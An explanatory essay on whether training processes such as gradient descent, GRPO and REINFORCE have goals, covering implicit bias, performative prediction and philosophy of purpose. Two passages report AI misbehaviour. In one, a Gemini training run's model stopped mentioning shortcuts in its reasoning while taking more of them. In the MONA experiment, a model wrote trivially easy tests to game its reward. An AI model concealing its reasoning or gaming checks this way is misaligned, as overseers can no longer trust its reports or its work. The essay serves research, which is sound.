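The last column measures how sharply the loss rises around the solution. The values fall as the step size grows, so larger steps lead to flatter solutions, even though the written loss is the same at all of them. This happens because gradient descent in continuous time leaves a² − b² unchanged, while each finite step multiplies it by 1 − (learning rate × error)², which brings a and b closer together in size.

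Barrett and Dherin found the same pattern in a two-parameter model of this kind, and then in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Higher learning rates led to flatter solutions and better accuracy on new pictures. A higher learning rate could have helped for some other reason, so they also added the penalty directly to the loss and trained at a low learning rate, and accuracy improved again.

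The modified loss has the same global minima as the original and doesn't help gradient descent escape from a local one. It also fails to describe gradient descent when steps are too long. With L = w²/2 and a learning rate of 2.1, each step multiplies w by −1.1, so w grows without limit, but smooth descent on the modified loss would shrink w to about 1% of its size in the time of one step.

The penalty also depends on the update rule. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to training on small random batches. Large models usually train with Adam, which scales each parameter's step separately and can have the opposite effect. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) proves that Adam's extra term involves a different measure of steepness and typically hinders reductions in that measure.

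### Which of the equally good solutions?

Even with very small steps, the update rule can affect which solution training reaches. Suppose a model has to satisfy u + 2v = 5, and both parameters start at zero. The slope of the loss for v is always twice the slope for u, so gradient descent moves in a straight line to u = 1 and v = 2, the solution with the smallest u² + v². A rule that moved every parameter by the same amount, as Adam roughly does in its first steps, would stop at about 1.67 for both.

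In this case, gradient descent finds the solution nearest to its starting point, which is also the smallest one only if it starts at zero. If it starts at u = 5 and v = 0, it stays there because the loss is already zero, even though a solution with smaller parameters exists.

A better-known example comes from classification. If a straight line can separate the cats from the dogs in a dataset, many other lines usually can too. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the usual loss eventually turns towards the line with the largest margin, the one farthest from its nearest example.

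The usual loss on a correctly classified example is roughly e^(−s), where s is the score the model gives to the right answer. An example with a score of 5 contributes about 150 times as much loss as one with a score of 10. Doubling all the parameters doubles both scores, which raises the ratio to about 22,000. As the parameters grow, nearly all of the loss's slope comes from the examples closest to the line separating the classes, so they determine its position. The remaining error in the line's direction shrinks roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

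This preference comes partly from the loss, since it depends on that exponential, but it also depends on the update rule. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved in 2025 that a family of other update rules also finds a largest margin on such data, each under its own measure of parameter size. Different rules can therefore reach different solutions from the same loss.

The stated objective leaves even more open in reinforcement learning on language models. Ahmadi and colleagues, for example, describe trajectory locking, in which training settles on a few of the sequences of steps that earn the same reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* reports that this can hurt accuracy later. It proves, under certain assumptions about the size of the updates, that GRPO and two related methods come to put nearly all the probability for a problem on one way of solving it. In its experiments, accuracy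 rose for a while and then dropped abruptly, even with penalties for drifting from an earlier model.

Both papers propose adding the missing preference to the training objective. Ahmadi and colleagues train towards a target in which equally rewarded paths keep the relative shares that a frozen earlier model gave them. The other paper adds a term that keeps the different methods improving at similar rates, and reports gains of up to 13.4 percentage points over existing methods.

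### Updates that are the slope of nothing

So far there has always been some loss, written or modified, whose slope the program roughly follows. Some widely used updates don't have one.

Temporal-difference learning trains a model to predict future reward by comparing each prediction with the next one. Suppose a game always goes from room X to room Y and then ends with a reward of 1. The model keeps a prediction for each room, x and y. The program moves y towards 1, the reward that follows, and moves x towards y. Leaving out the learning rate, the updates are

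y − x for x, and 1 − y for y.

These can't be the slopes of any smooth surface. On a smooth surface, the effect of y on the slope in the x direction equals the effect of x on the slope in the y direction. Here, raising y by 1 raises the update for x by 1, but raising x doesn't change the update for y. On a landscape with these slopes, a walker who went around a square would return to the start at a different height, which is impossible. As *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, Barnard showed in 1993 that methods of this type aren't true gradient descent.

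The predictions in the example still end up at the correct point, (1, 1), and with small steps their distance from it falls the whole way. So an update can steadily lower a quantity without being that quantity's gradient. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) proves a general result of this kind for models whose predictions are weighted sums of fixed features. The average update has enough in common with the gradient of a certain bowl-shaped function to make progress on that function. It is exactly that gradient if the environment is reversible, which roughly means that a recording of the environment would look equally normal played backwards.

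Neural networks have no such general guarantee. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) notes that the update may oscillate or diverge with them. If the parameters ever cycle back to earlier values, no fixed function of them can have decreased throughout the cycle, because it would end at the value it started with.

*Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) offers another description of the update, in which each step lowers a loss whose target is computed from the current predictions and held fixed. In the game, the program lowers (y − x)²/2 by changing x while treating y as fixed. Then y changes too, so the next step has a different loss. This description is accurate, but a loss that changes at every step is a poor candidate for the one goal of the whole process.

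A similar problem affects many policy-gradient methods. REINFORCE follows the gradient of expected reward on average, but developers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The correct gradient of this discounted total also gives less weight to updates for actions taken later in an attempt. Most programs leave out that second weighting, so their updates don't follow the gradient of the discounted total.

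*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. In its example, a policy must choose to go on to a second state and then choose again to collect a reward of 1. Each choice has its own parameter. If the policy picks each option half the time and the discount factor γ is 0.5, the first parameter's update changes by about 0.03 per unit change in the second parameter, while the second's update changes by about 0.06 per unit change in the first. These rates would have to be equal for the update to be a gradient, and they are equal when there is no discounting.

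They also built a case in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing option A in every state. In the first state, A earns 1 and B earns −1. In the next, A earns −2 and then 100, while B earns 2 and then −100. Always choosing A gives a total of 99, and always choosing B gives −99. With γ at zero, the program credits each choice only with its immediate reward. The first state then pushes the policy towards A with a strength of 2p(1 − p), and the second pushes it towards B with twice that strength, so the policy ends up always choosing B. That is the worst policy whether only the first reward counts or all of them do.

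All eight of the popular algorithms that Nota and Thomas reviewed leave out the second weighting, and only one of the eight papers that introduced them mentions it. The algorithms also differ from the example in other ways, so they may not all behave as it does. PPO, for instance, follows the gradient of a temporary objective for each batch of data. The shortcut works well in practice, and Nota and Thomas call the reason an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats it as an inexact way of raising the undiscounted total. That seems reasonable where the shortcut works, but in the example the undiscounted total falls to its minimum.

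### What happens with language models

Reinforcement learning on language models usually doesn't discount rewards, so it avoids that problem, but it has others. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues pointed out that the original GRPO divides each answer's update by the answer's length in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 above the average for its question and a wrong one scores 1 below. Each token then gets the following push.

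| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong answer | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Dividing by answer length encourages short correct answers more than long ones and discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. A model that can't solve a problem may therefore drift towards longer wrong answers, even though the reward in this set-up doesn't depend on length. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with another that adjusts for how much the rewards vary, and found that wrong answers grew less while accuracy held up. The formula probably caused some of the growth in answer length that people had attributed to a model learning to think harder.

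*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with rewards given at random, whatever the answer. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Because the rewards were random, every policy had the same expected reward, yet training still moved the model in a consistent direction.

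Shao and colleagues traced this to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than about a fifth. A token with a probability of 2% reaches its ceiling at 2.4%. For a token at 85%, the ceiling would be 102%, so clipping doesn't limit its rise. They argued that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. This model wrote out computer code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers before training and more than 90% afterwards, and the answers with code were more often correct. When they switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement. Models from the Llama and OLMo families, which had different tendencies, gained little or nothing from random rewards even with clipping.

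Other researchers disputed how much the model had really improved. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in 2025 that several such papers, including this one, had understated starting accuracies, which would exaggerate the gains. Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, it could complete the rest word for word about 55% of the time, but it never could for questions in a newer set. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Peter Chen and colleagues later found that clipping does make answers more predictable under random rewards, but that greater predictability alone isn't enough to raise accuracy. They also suggested that random rewards might sometimes help even without leaked test questions.

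The dispute bears more on what the model learned than on the point about the objective. Training may have brought out a useful habit or memorised answers, but it can't have done so because either one earned more reward.

An update can also follow the score faithfully and still teach the model something unwanted. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the model's written reasoning affected its score. If taking shortcuts lowers a score like that, the model can improve it either by no longer taking them or by no longer writing about them.

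During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs in the solutions, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

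In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning, rather than something else in training, made the model mention shortcuts less often. Someone who knew that the reasoning affected the score could have predicted that the model might stop mentioning them.

### Can we write down the real objective afterwards?

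Defenders of the idea that training minimizes something can reply that perhaps the written loss is only part of the objective, and the real objective is whatever the loss, the step size, the clipping and the rest of the training procedure together minimize.

For any finished run whose parameters never returned to an earlier setting, we can easily construct an objective that the run lowered at every step. We give the starting parameters a score of 1,000, the next setting 999, the one after that 998, and so on, with smooth slopes in between. But we can only write this score down after watching the run, and it is useless for predicting another run from a different starting point.

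When there is only one parameter, we know without watching the training that any smooth rule for changing it follows the slope of some curve. The rule that led to the worst policy in Nota and Thomas's example follows the slope of the sum of the first two rewards and ignores the third. This description is more useful than the list of scores because we can work it out from the rewards in advance, and it correctly predicts that the policy will choose B. It also predicts that changing the third reward from 100 to a million would make no difference.

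An effective objective is informative if we can derive it from the update rule before the run and it could turn out to be wrong. Barrett and Dherin's modified loss meets both conditions. It implied that higher learning rates would lead to flatter solutions, and that adding the penalty by hand should help in the same way. They wrote that their prediction would have been in doubt if adding the penalty had not helped. In GRPO, the push per token acts as an effective score that ranks a long wrong answer above a short one. This implied that removing the division would slow the growth in length of wrong answers, and it did. Even this score isn't fixed, because GRPO measures each answer against the model's average, which changes during training. By contrast, "gradient descent prefers small parameters" gives the wrong answer for a run that starts at u = 5 and v = 0.

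Even a good effective objective may be an odd thing to call a goal. The penalty on steepness is proportional to the learning rate, so a developer who halves the learning rate also halves the penalty, and one who switches to Adam may reverse it. A hiker who wants to camp on flat ground will look for it whether their steps are long or short, but in these training runs the step size helps create the bias toward flatness. The bias toward long wrong answers similarly depends on one division in the formula.

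## Does training take the steps that something seeking low loss would take?

Gradient descent moves downhill on the loss, and something seeking a low loss would usually take the same next step, so describing gradient descent as seeking a low loss rarely misleads people. The steps differ when a model affects the data that developers later train it on.

### When a model changes its own data

A bank that expects a customer to default may charge that customer more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Chatbots also affect how their users behave. According to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), laboratory evidence suggests that people change how they write to a language model as they get used to it, and use it less after seeing it make mistakes.

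When using a model changes the data it encounters, developers usually retrain it on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model that this might lead to. A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that the stable model's use produces, so retraining doesn't change it. An optimal model has the lowest realized loss, which is a model's loss on the data that its own use produces.

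Suppose a program decides how heavily a website promotes cooking videos. Promotion at level θ costs θ²/2 and earns zθ, where z is how interested viewers are. The loss is the cost minus the earnings,

θ²/2 − zθ,

so a negative loss is a profit. Promotion also makes viewers more interested, and the average of z is 1 + 0.25θ.

Retraining treats the latest value of z as fixed. The slope of the loss is then θ − z, so the loss is lowest where θ equals z. If the website starts with no promotion, z is 1 and retraining sets θ to 1. Interest then rises to 1.25, so the next round sets θ to 1.25, and the one after that sets it to 1.31. The process settles at 1.33, where the realized loss is −0.89. But substituting the formula for interest into the loss gives a realized loss of 0.25θ² − θ, which is lowest at θ = 2, where it is −1.

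Retraining would even abandon the best setting if it started there.

| Promotion θ | Interest that follows | Loss on the data in hand | Realized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.50 | | −1.00 |
| 1.50 | 1.38 | −1.13 | −0.94 |
| 1.38 | 1.34 | −0.95 | −0.90 |
| 1.34 | 1.34 | −0.90 | −0.89 |

Every round of full retraining finds the lowest loss on the data in hand but makes the realized loss worse. Taking one small gradient step per round instead leads to the same stable point more slowly.

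Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, point out that ordinary gradient descent leaves out part of the slope of the realized loss. That loss changes with θ partly because the model's decisions change and partly because the data change in response, and gradient descent uses only the first part. At θ = 1.33, the first part of the slope is zero and the second is −0.33, so more promotion would still lower the realized loss. Their method estimates the second part by comparing the data from successive versions of the model, then adds it to the first. It requires some assumptions about the form of the data.

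In the video example, raising θ from 0 to 1 raised interest by 0.25. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to calculate the strength of a model's influence from two successive rounds in cases like this one, so somebody who wanted the lowest realized loss could go straight to θ = 2. Ordinary retraining goes to 1.25 because its update rule never compares one round with another.

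The "seeks" in Hardt's title refers to convergence. Suppose a website gives more prominence to videos with high predicted watch time, so that the actual watch time equals a video's quality plus three times the prediction. Plain retraining would push the predictions up without limit. If developers add a large enough penalty on big predictions, retraining settles on predictions proportional to quality. With a penalty of 6 in Hardt's formula, videos of quality 2 and 1 get predictions of 0.5 and 0.25, which are far below the actual watch times but rank the videos correctly.

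Without such help, retraining may never settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts more than ½ and 1 if it predicts less. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and its squared error is always 1, the largest possible. A constant prediction of ½ would have an error of 0.25. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that sudden jumps in the data are common in practice, because people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold.

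Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss function has strong enough curvature and the data respond only weakly to the model.

Developers may not want the model with the lowest loss. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 70%, plus a quarter of the amount by which the model's forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 76.7% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 76.7% of the time. But a forecast of 90% gives the lowest average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Something that pursued low loss would therefore forecast 90%, whereas retraining on the results would move the forecast back toward 76.7%.

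### Learners that make their own data easier

A program that recommends news can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its readers' clicks, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learners make their task easier, as in the second case.

In one test, a model predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best immediate guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number removes all the variation from the first number at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by 1 at the next step. Something seeking a low total error would therefore make that guess at every step.

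In the other test, a policy plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The policy averages 0 per step if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. The researchers set REINFORCE to count only the immediate reward.

Ordinary gradient descent and REINFORCE almost never learned to make the sacrifice in these tests. The researchers then added population-based training without changing the loss or the reward. This outer loop runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent copying, the learners often gave the higher-loss guess or cooperated.

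The outer loop favoured these learners because it compared them at the end of an interval, when they had begun to benefit from their earlier sacrifices. It could do so even when the interval was a single step, since a learner that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating one step ago and is now receiving the benefit. Copying whatever had recently done well was enough to produce a result that looks like planning, without either loop making a forecast.

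Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which showing an article made readers more interested in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner and changed readers' interests more. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop changed readers' interests more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers had built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the finding is that the outer loop increased it.

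Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another, mostly prevented the effect in the two simple tests but did not work for the news site.

Q-learning sometimes made the sacrifice without an outer loop. It estimates how much reward each action brings, here by keeping an average for each, and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In 10 of 30 runs it settled on cooperating most of the time, though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. Because it tends to repeat its last move, it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its average for cooperating can therefore be as high as its average for defecting, even though defecting always earns 0.5 more at that moment. The researchers had started it with a bad experience of defecting, and without one it always learned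 to defect.

### How far ahead an update gives credit

Reinforcement learning usually divides experience into episodes, such as single games or conversations. For each action, a typical policy-gradient update adds up the rewards from then until the end of the episode:

change in parameters ∝ Σₜ (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T) · ∂ log π(aₜ)/∂θ,

where T is the last step. An action thus gets credit for whatever follows it in the same episode and for nothing after T.

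The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, describes a policy that each day can either take a reward of 1 for itself or leave a reward of 10 for the next day. If each day is an episode, taking earns 1 more than leaving on Monday, so the average update makes taking more likely. If the policy leaves the 10 anyway, then on Tuesday it gets 11 for taking and 10 for leaving, so taking still earns 1 more.

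Carlsmith wondered whether an unexpectedly good Tuesday might still reinforce the kind of policy that produced it. With REINFORCE, it doesn't on average, because the agent gets the extra 10 whichever choice it makes, so the 10 cancels out of the average update. Q-learning can behave differently because its averages mix good days with bad ones.

If an episode lasts two days, Monday's choice also gets credit for Tuesday's reward. Leaving now gets 9 more credit than taking on Monday, while taking still gets 1 more on Tuesday. Training therefore pushes a policy with the same probabilities on both days towards leaving, by a net 8, even though only the end of the episode has changed.

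The essay *Partial Agency* gives a similar account of models that learn from correct answers. Suppose a model answers one question slightly worse in a way that makes the next one easier. The lower loss on the second question strengthens whatever in the model answered it, but not whatever made it easy. Other parts of the model that can answer easy questions also benefit, without having done worse on the first question. This behavior can persist if the same parameters happen to do both jobs, but the essay describes this as fragile.

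The essay also questions whether ignoring a way to lower the loss counts against being an agent. A sensible person whose belief doesn't match the world changes the belief, and we wouldn't say that weather forecasters lack goals because they don't try to cause the storms they predict. The essay calls this "partial agency" and suggests that most learning probably produces it. This is a fair objection to treating shortsightedness as proof that training pursues no goals. However, a forecaster who refused to seed clouds could still know that seeding them would improve the forecasts, whereas in the video example the viewers' response doesn't enter the update at all.

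The period over which training assigns credit can differ from what developers call an episode. Carlsmith points out that training a language model to predict the next token also shapes how it processes early tokens, in ways that help it predict later ones. Anyone who treated each token as an episode would wrongly conclude that training never rewards preparation. A six-month training run can't be shaped by consequences that appear after it ends, though a person who scores the model can reward it for consequences they predict.

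*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) replaced a long horizon with an evaluator's predictions of how useful each step would be later. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task, then wrote a program and was rewarded if it passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the test-writing step credit for the program's later score, and the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. When the researchers credited each step only with its immediate reward and the evaluator's prediction, the model's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on good independent tests. The researchers warn that a model trained this way won't learn good strategies whose value the evaluator can't foresee.

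Other developers have extended the horizon. For *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a language model for office work, a training episode can contain several sequences of actions, with a single reward at the end. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) lets a model attempt one task several times, keeps a record of every attempt, and trains the model across them. An early attempt that fails but reveals something useful can then get credit for a later success.

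Even a long episode may leave out some of a policy's effects. For example, a program that directs traffic changes where congestion occurs, which changes the environment for the next round of training. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies policies that are stable under such changes. The definition of stability compares a policy with alternatives in the environment that the policy itself has produced, ignoring how each alternative would change that environment. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods in this field all aimed at stable policies, which can fall short of the best. The paper proposes a method that aims at the best policy, taking into account the policy's effects on the environment.

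### Detours, data and exploration

A person who wanted a low loss would accept a temporary increase if they knew it led to a much lower loss later. Gradient descent can raise the loss by accident, but, like natural selection, it never takes a step because of where later steps could lead.

Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, can get a model over a ridge in the loss. Each step includes a large part of the previous one, often 90%. Suppose the loss falls by 1 per unit for ten units and then rises equally steeply. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent moves 0.1 per step and gets stuck at the bottom. With 90% momentum, the model is moving about 0.85 per step as it passes the bottom, and it climbs about two units up the other side. If the climb is only one unit long, the model crosses the ridge. It would cross even if the next valley were shallower than the last, and it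 would turn back from a climb of three units even if the best solution lay just beyond it.

Noise from random batches also helps, since it can knock a model out of a shallow valley in the loss more easily than out of a deep one. This favours deep valleys without first locating them. Developers commonly reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, which determines when this random movement stops.

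Gradient descent doesn't choose its data. A bank, for instance, only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them. If its model wrongly rejects some group, the bank gets no repayment data from that group to correct the mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on observed outcomes can mislead the model and undermine the guarantee that it will reach a stable point. A lender who wanted accurate predictions might make a few small loans to people the model rejects and see whether they repay. The paper's method instead minimizes a worst-case loss, using a range of plausible probabilities for the outcomes.

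Developers can supply some of this missing judgement with a curriculum, which gives the model easy problems before hard ones. In GRPO, a problem that the model always solves or always fails produces no update, because every answer scores the same as the average. A problem it solves half the time is much more informative, so developers can also write a program that selects such problems. The update rule then uses whichever problems the program selects.

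Exploration works in a similar way. REINFORCE never tries an unusual action to find out what it does, but developers can add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so that exploring is rewarded immediately. Some extra rewards come from neural networks that learn during the run. In experiments with these, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) trained the networks from the start but withheld their outputs from the policy for the first 5,000 episodes, because the early outputs might have been misleading. The researchers decided when the outputs were good enough to use.

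The improved process could still be pursuing something even though people added these parts. Natural selection gave animals their curiosity, and we still say that a curious animal is looking for something. A better reason for doubt is that the added parts mostly don't respond to whether they are helping. The usual bonus for unfamiliar states keeps rewarding novelty whether or not it leads to more of the original reward, so a policy could collect the bonus by watching a screen of random static. If that happens, developers may notice and change the bonus.

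## If lowering a quantity is enough for having a goal, is a rolling ball an agent?

Gradient descent usually lowers the loss, although it misses many opportunities to do so. Many ordinary things also reliably lower some quantity, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that lowering the loss is enough to count as having a goal.

Put a ball in a shallow valley filled with thick syrup. The syrup keeps the ball from building up speed, so the ball creeps downhill at a rate proportional to the slope. Over a short time t, its position x changes by

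x → x − kt · dh/dx,

where h is the height of the ground and k is larger for a heavier ball or a thinner syrup. If we replace the height with the loss and kt with the learning rate, this is the formula for gradient descent. For example, if the height is (x − 3)² and kt is 0.1, the formula takes the ball from 0 to 0.6, just as one step of gradient descent did with the same function as its loss. A real ball would only reach 0.54, because the slope gets gentler along the way, but the gap disappears as the time intervals shrink. The usual additions to gradient descent have counterparts too. In a thinner liquid the ball gains momentum, and shaking the valley has an effect like that of the noise from random batches.

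If gradient descent has the goal of a low loss merely because it keeps moving the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss, then a ball rolling downhill has the goal of being low. Hardly anyone believes that about the ball. So either lowering a quantity isn't enough for having a goal, or gradient descent does something more than the ball does.

The fact that training runs on a computer doesn't show that it has a goal and the ball doesn't. A physicist simulating the ball would write a program that repeatedly works out the slope from a formula for the height and subtracts a small multiple of it from the position. A developer who used the same formula as a loss would write the same program and call it training, so if the developer's program has a goal, the physicist's does too.

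The objection can also be made without physics. Whatever a system does, we can define a function that equals 1 if the system does exactly that and 0 otherwise, so the system maximizes this function. Abel and colleagues give similar examples. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. They also mention the well-known result that, when we infer a system's reward function from its behaviour, a function that gives zero reward for everything is consistent with any behaviour.

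Functions like these are easy to dismiss because they would have fitted whatever the system did. The ball is a harder case, because anyone who knows the shape of the valley can predict where the ball will stop, and that prediction would be wrong if the ball rolled uphill.

### Purpose as feedback

Scientists and philosophers had a similar dispute between 1943 and 1950. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

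*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives a classification of behaviour meant to cover both machines and animals. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes straight from outside, as when somebody throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite correlation in space or time with something else. A target-seeking torpedo has such a final condition, but a clock does not, however orderly its movement. Behaviour involves feedback, in the paper's sense, if the remaining error controls it while it is under way. A snake striking at a frog has a purpose but may get no feedback, because the strike is too quick to correct.

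In this classification, the ball is passive because it only uses up the energy it gained when somebody lifted it. A computer running gradient descent is active because its power comes from the mains, not the data. It also uses feedback. In the example with the sacks, the gradient of −8 was the error of −4 kg multiplied by the number of sacks, so a larger error would have led to a larger correction.

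Gradient descent can also fail in the way they describe. They imagine a machine that overshoots a moving target, corrects too strongly, and swings more and more widely. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, may similarly spill a glass of water when lifting it to their mouths. In gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.6, the model's prediction for the sacks is first 4 kg too low, then 5.6 kg too high, then 7.8 kg too low.

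"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" would presumably class gradient descent as purposeful behavior that uses feedback but not prediction. The paper's example of this is a bloodhound following a trail, whereas its cat predicts, running to where the mouse is going to be. REINFORCE fits less well because a reward of 4 isn't a distance from anything. Subtracting a baseline turns the reward into a difference, but often that is the difference from a recent average rather than from a final condition.

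However, only the energy requirement excludes the ball, and that requirement seems to have little to do with purpose. The physicist's simulation of the ball meets it as easily as training does.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to much of this scheme. The scheme defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and Taylor pointed out that a perfectly still object would then be behaving whenever other things moved around it. He also noted that the scheme left "correlation" undefined, though the word ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. In that sense, a stone that rolls up against a wall reaches a correlation with the wall.

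Taylor also found it difficult to identify a lifeless thing's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship ends up in a definite relation to the ship, but also to the seabed and the nearest lighthouse. Perhaps we pick out the ship as the goal only because we know why navies fire torpedoes.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the earlier paper. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked whether replacing the driver with sensors and mechanical controls would matter to an analysis of the car's behaviour.

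Feedback partly answers Taylor's worry about identifying the goal. The torpedo's steering responds to its direction from the ship, not from the lighthouse. Likewise, a training run may end with a low loss, large parameters and a warm machine room, but the program calculates its steps from the slope of the loss, not from the temperature of the room. But the slope of the ground guides the ball in the same way, so feedback can show what a system's goal would be if it had one, but not that it has one.

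### Marbles, pendulums and kidneys

Later defenders of this approach dropped the requirement about energy and relied on persistence and plasticity. The best known was the philosopher Ernest Nagel. *Teleology* explains that he thought goal-directed systems were an important class of complex systems, but that we could describe them fully in mechanical terms.

Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains the problem with defining goal-directedness as persistence and plasticity. A mammal's body keeps its blood at about 90% water, because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that depend on the concentration. The system returns to 90% after a disturbance (persistence) and can reach it from above or below (plasticity). But a marble in a bowl also has both properties, as does a pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind. Nagel admitted that if all such things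 counted as goal-directed, the term would apply to nearly every process and be superfluous.

People tried to exclude the marble by adding another condition for having goals, reasonably assuming that marbles and pendulums are too simple to have them. Bedau considers several versions of this condition.

| Added condition | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system. | A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature passes. |
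| At least two independent forces restore it. | A steel pendulum with a magnet underneath passes. |
| These forces also work in coordination. | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood. |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring ones. | Most real goal-directed systems fail, because their corrections match the disturbances. |
| The same, apart from any balance that the system's own structure creates. | A marble in a bowl passes. |

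The last condition was Nagel's own, and he explained it with the governor on a steam engine, which has rotating arms that spread as the engine speeds up and reduce the supply of steam. No law of nature links an engine's speed to the spread of metal arms, so if somebody disconnects the governor, the engine's speed is no longer regulated. Similarly, if a developer disconnects the update rule in training, nothing makes the loss fall. But Bedau points out that a marble also stops returning to the centre if somebody shatters the bowl.

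He also rejects the suggestion that a system with persistence and plasticity has a goal if people take an interest in where it ends up. Undiscovered animals have goals that nobody takes an interest in, and somebody could care a lot about where a marble ends up without giving it a goal. Likewise, developers don't give the training process a goal by caring about the loss.

Bedau traces these failures to the attempt to define goals without mentioning value. The right amount of water in the blood is good for the mammal, but it is hard to see how anything could be good for a marble. A low loss is useful to the developers, but it doesn't seem to benefit the training process. If having a goal requires that something can be good for the system, then neither the ball nor gradient descent has a goal, whether or not the two are alike.

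### Flint's optimizing systems

More recent writers have tried to define optimization instead of purpose. *Defining optimization* treats this as an unsolved problem and lists "trivial optimization" among the difficult cases. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) proposes that an optimizing system is one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with materials and a blueprint. If somebody removes some walls overnight, the builders replace them the next day.

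The essay also describes a short program that uses gradient descent to find the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly lowers (x² − 2)². If somebody changes the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and still reaches 1.414. Flint notes that this is unusual, since most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if somebody changed a variable mid-calculation.

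The program doesn't work from every starting number, although Flint suggests that any will do. If somebody overwrites the guess with −1, the program ends at −1.414. With 0, it stops there because the slope is zero. With 30, the next guesses are about −78 and 1,800, and they keep growing in magnitude. The definition still holds, because Flint accepts that every optimizing system has limits beyond which it won't recover.

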